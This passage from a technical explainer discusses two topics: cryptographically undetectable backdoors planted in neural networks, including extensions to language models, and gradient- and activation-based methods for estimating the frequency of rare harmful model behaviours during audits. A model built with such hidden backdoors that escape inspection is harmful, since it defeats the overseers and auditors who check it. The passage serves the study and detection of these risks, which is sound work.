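A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so x and x + z collide. The second constraint keeps the outputs of the whole network close too. It also ensures that any collision in the network is a collision in the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies.

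Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference for any x and x + z)

Any value above 1 gives the trainer an advantage. For a network of depth d, they prove that the strength is at least of the order of

αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2 + ε) · γ^(d−1))

Here α is the slope of the activation function for negative inputs, γ limits how unevenly the later layers stretch different directions, and ε can be any positive number. The term 2^(n/m) makes the advantage grow exponentially with the amount of compression. The honest and backdoored networks are also statistically close, so no test can distinguish them with an advantage much larger than √(m/n), however much computation it uses.

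The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The network's first layer compressed 784 pixel values to 256 values. A simple classifier using the network's outputs classified about 89% of the test images correctly. The backdoor made the outputs for two different images much closer together than the outputs for two typical images of the same kind of clothing.

At this size, however, the theorem guarantees very little. The compression term is 2^(784/256), or about 8, while √(nm) is 448, so the guaranteed strength is far below 1 if the unspecified constants are moderate. The statistical bound is also weak, since √(256/784) is 0.57. The demonstration shows that a network under these constraints can learn something useful, but not that the network contains a provably secure backdoor.

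A second experiment tested the search problem with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The best results from three search algorithms were about 200 to 400 million times as large as the planted one. This supports the hardness claim, although Bogdanov and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The planted collision was also so close that a test with unlimited computing power could detect that the matrix was unusual, so the proof of undetectability doesn't cover this experiment either.

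#### How far this is from language models

Language models do not meet the theorem's constraints, because training changes their first layer and nothing forces their later layers to preserve differences between inputs. The theorem does not cover even an ordinary image classifier with ten classes, because the classifier's last layers compress. The theorem is also about two inputs with similar outputs, which is a different problem from finding a prompt that makes a model write something harmful.

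According to Bogdanov and colleagues, later work by Kalavasis and colleagues extends undetectable backdoors to some language models. The method relies on program obfuscation that is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the versions of those models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits. These results prove that an input can exist and be infeasible to find, but they give no reason to think that this explains a typical failed search on a deployed model.

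### Using gradients to estimate a frequency

If random sampling finds no cases and a search finds some, a researcher can combine the two methods to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the behaviour, then gives each one a weight that corrects for the bias. Let p(x) be the probability of an input under the distribution of interest, q(x) its probability under the new one, and B(x) a function that is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Then

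frequency = Σₓ p(x)B(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · B(x)

The frequency is therefore the average of B(x)·p(x)/q(x) over samples from q. This holds for any q that gives some probability to every input that has the behaviour and can occur under p.

Suppose the behaviour occurs exactly when one token appears in a certain position, and p gives that token a probability of one in a million. If q raises this to one half, about half of the samples show the behaviour, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The average over all samples is then about 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. A hundred samples give a typical error of 10%, whereas sampling from p would need 100 million for the same precision.

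*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses gradients to construct q in two ways. The behaviour studied is the model giving a chosen token the highest next-token logit. The inputs are short texts whose tokens are independent.

Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. For token w at position i,

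qᵢ(w) ∝ pᵢ(w) · exp(sᵢ(w)/T)

Here sᵢ(w) is the slope of the target logit for that token, averaged over sampled texts, and the temperature T sets how strongly q favours tokens with high slopes. The method is quick and gives q(x) exactly, but it can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target token has the highest logit only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps on average, so the slopes may not reveal the pattern.

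The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the whole text:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(z_t(x)/T)

where z_t is the target's logit. Nobody can draw samples from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk from text to text. GCG's token-swap step, with the replacement drawn at random, proposes each move. A forward pass then gives the new logit, and a rule accepts or rejects the move so that, in the long run, the walk visits each text in proportion to q. A walk that is too short can miss whole groups of texts, and the method must also estimate the constant that makes q sum to 1.

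#### The benchmark and its results

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of text, including one of hexadecimal characters. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts per distribution to obtain reference values. They selected target tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) calls to the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling has a 48% chance of producing a token with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a 0.007% chance for one with a frequency of 10⁻⁹. The reference values are also rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a typical error of about 50%.

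The two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, gave the best estimates. Two methods that extrapolate from the model's activations came next, and ordinary sampling came last. ITGIS tended to do better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, which makes sense if larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The scoring rule affects this ranking. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio r of the true frequency to the estimate:

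loss = r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. They therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted formula, axᶜ + b, which can turn a zero into a positive number. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting a, b and c requires true frequencies for similar tokens, which nobody would have when auditing a new model.

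Parulekar and Liu tested the methods on the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they did not need the correction. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often returned estimates of exactly zero. The correction probably helped these two methods rank first in the original comparison.

### When no example can be found

An importance-sampling estimate is an average of weights over the cases found. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, however common the behaviour is. The estimate can also be too low when the search does find cases. Suppose two different triggers each have a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the gradient almost always leads to the first. Almost every run will then give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true total, and you can't tell from the samples that the other half is missing. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because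 a very rare run would hit the second trigger and give it an enormous weight.

A behaviour's frequency can be easy to estimate even when finding an example is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so each should have a frequency of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

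The same is true of close collisions in a random matrix. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, each output of Az is normally distributed over random matrices, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that a given list z of 1s and −1s brings all ten outputs within 0.02 of zero is therefore about 10⁻²⁸. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, so we can calculate that a typical matrix should have over a hundred that qualify, even if we haven't found any of them.

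Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation applies this idea to trained models. It runs the model on ordinary texts, fits a distribution to its activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would give the target token the highest logit. The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit and treats this gap as normally distributed. The target has the highest logit when the gap is zero. If the gap has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.4, zero is five standard deviations from the mean and the estimated probability is 3 × 10⁻⁷, but if the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations away and the estimate is 10⁻⁹. A modest error in the fitted distribution can therefore change the estimate several hundredfold.

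The other version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), was more accurate. It splits each recorded activation vector into a part that affects the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 2¹⁶ texts into 2³² combinations, the same as the number of texts used to compute the reference values. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only rescales the activations to remove correlations, which doesn't guarantee independence. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD overestimated the frequencies, especially of the rarest tokens.

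#### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method starts with many activation vectors from a fitted distribution and keeps those that bring the target token closest to being the model's output. It copies these and moves the copies at random without letting their closeness fall below the current threshold, then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage.

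The random moves follow the gradient of the fitted distribution, so the method doesn't need a backward pass through the whole model. This gradient keeps the vectors typical of real activations, while the thresholds push them towards the target. But the estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution describes activations far from the average. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal texts to a poor fit there.

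When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who fears missing a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer QLD, but its estimates are not upper bounds.

#### Rare responses and estimates without samples

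Many risks depend on rare responses to an ordinary prompt. These experiments exclude such responses because the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. If a prompt produces the behaviour with probability μ, one case appears on average in every 1/μ responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the same scarcity makes it hard to train a helper model to produce such cases. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues that avoids this problem by changing the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then using importance sampling to correct the frequency.

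In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) train no helper and sample only from the original model. Their method regularly shifts more of its sampling to unfinished responses that seem, from the model's internal activations, more likely to end in the behaviour. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large language models. The activations only guide the search, so a behaviour that gives no early sign would still be hard to sample.

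The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, has since moved to simpler networks with random weights. Eric (2025) explains in *ARC progress update* that the centre reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents the conjecture behind this work, that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well.

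The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network's layers, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if the value entering a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has a mean of 0.40. In a wide random network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to normal and the calculation can be repeated. On wide networks, the method gave significantly better estimates than random sampling. The centre had yet to extend the results to trained networks, where these sums may no longer be close to normal because training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data.
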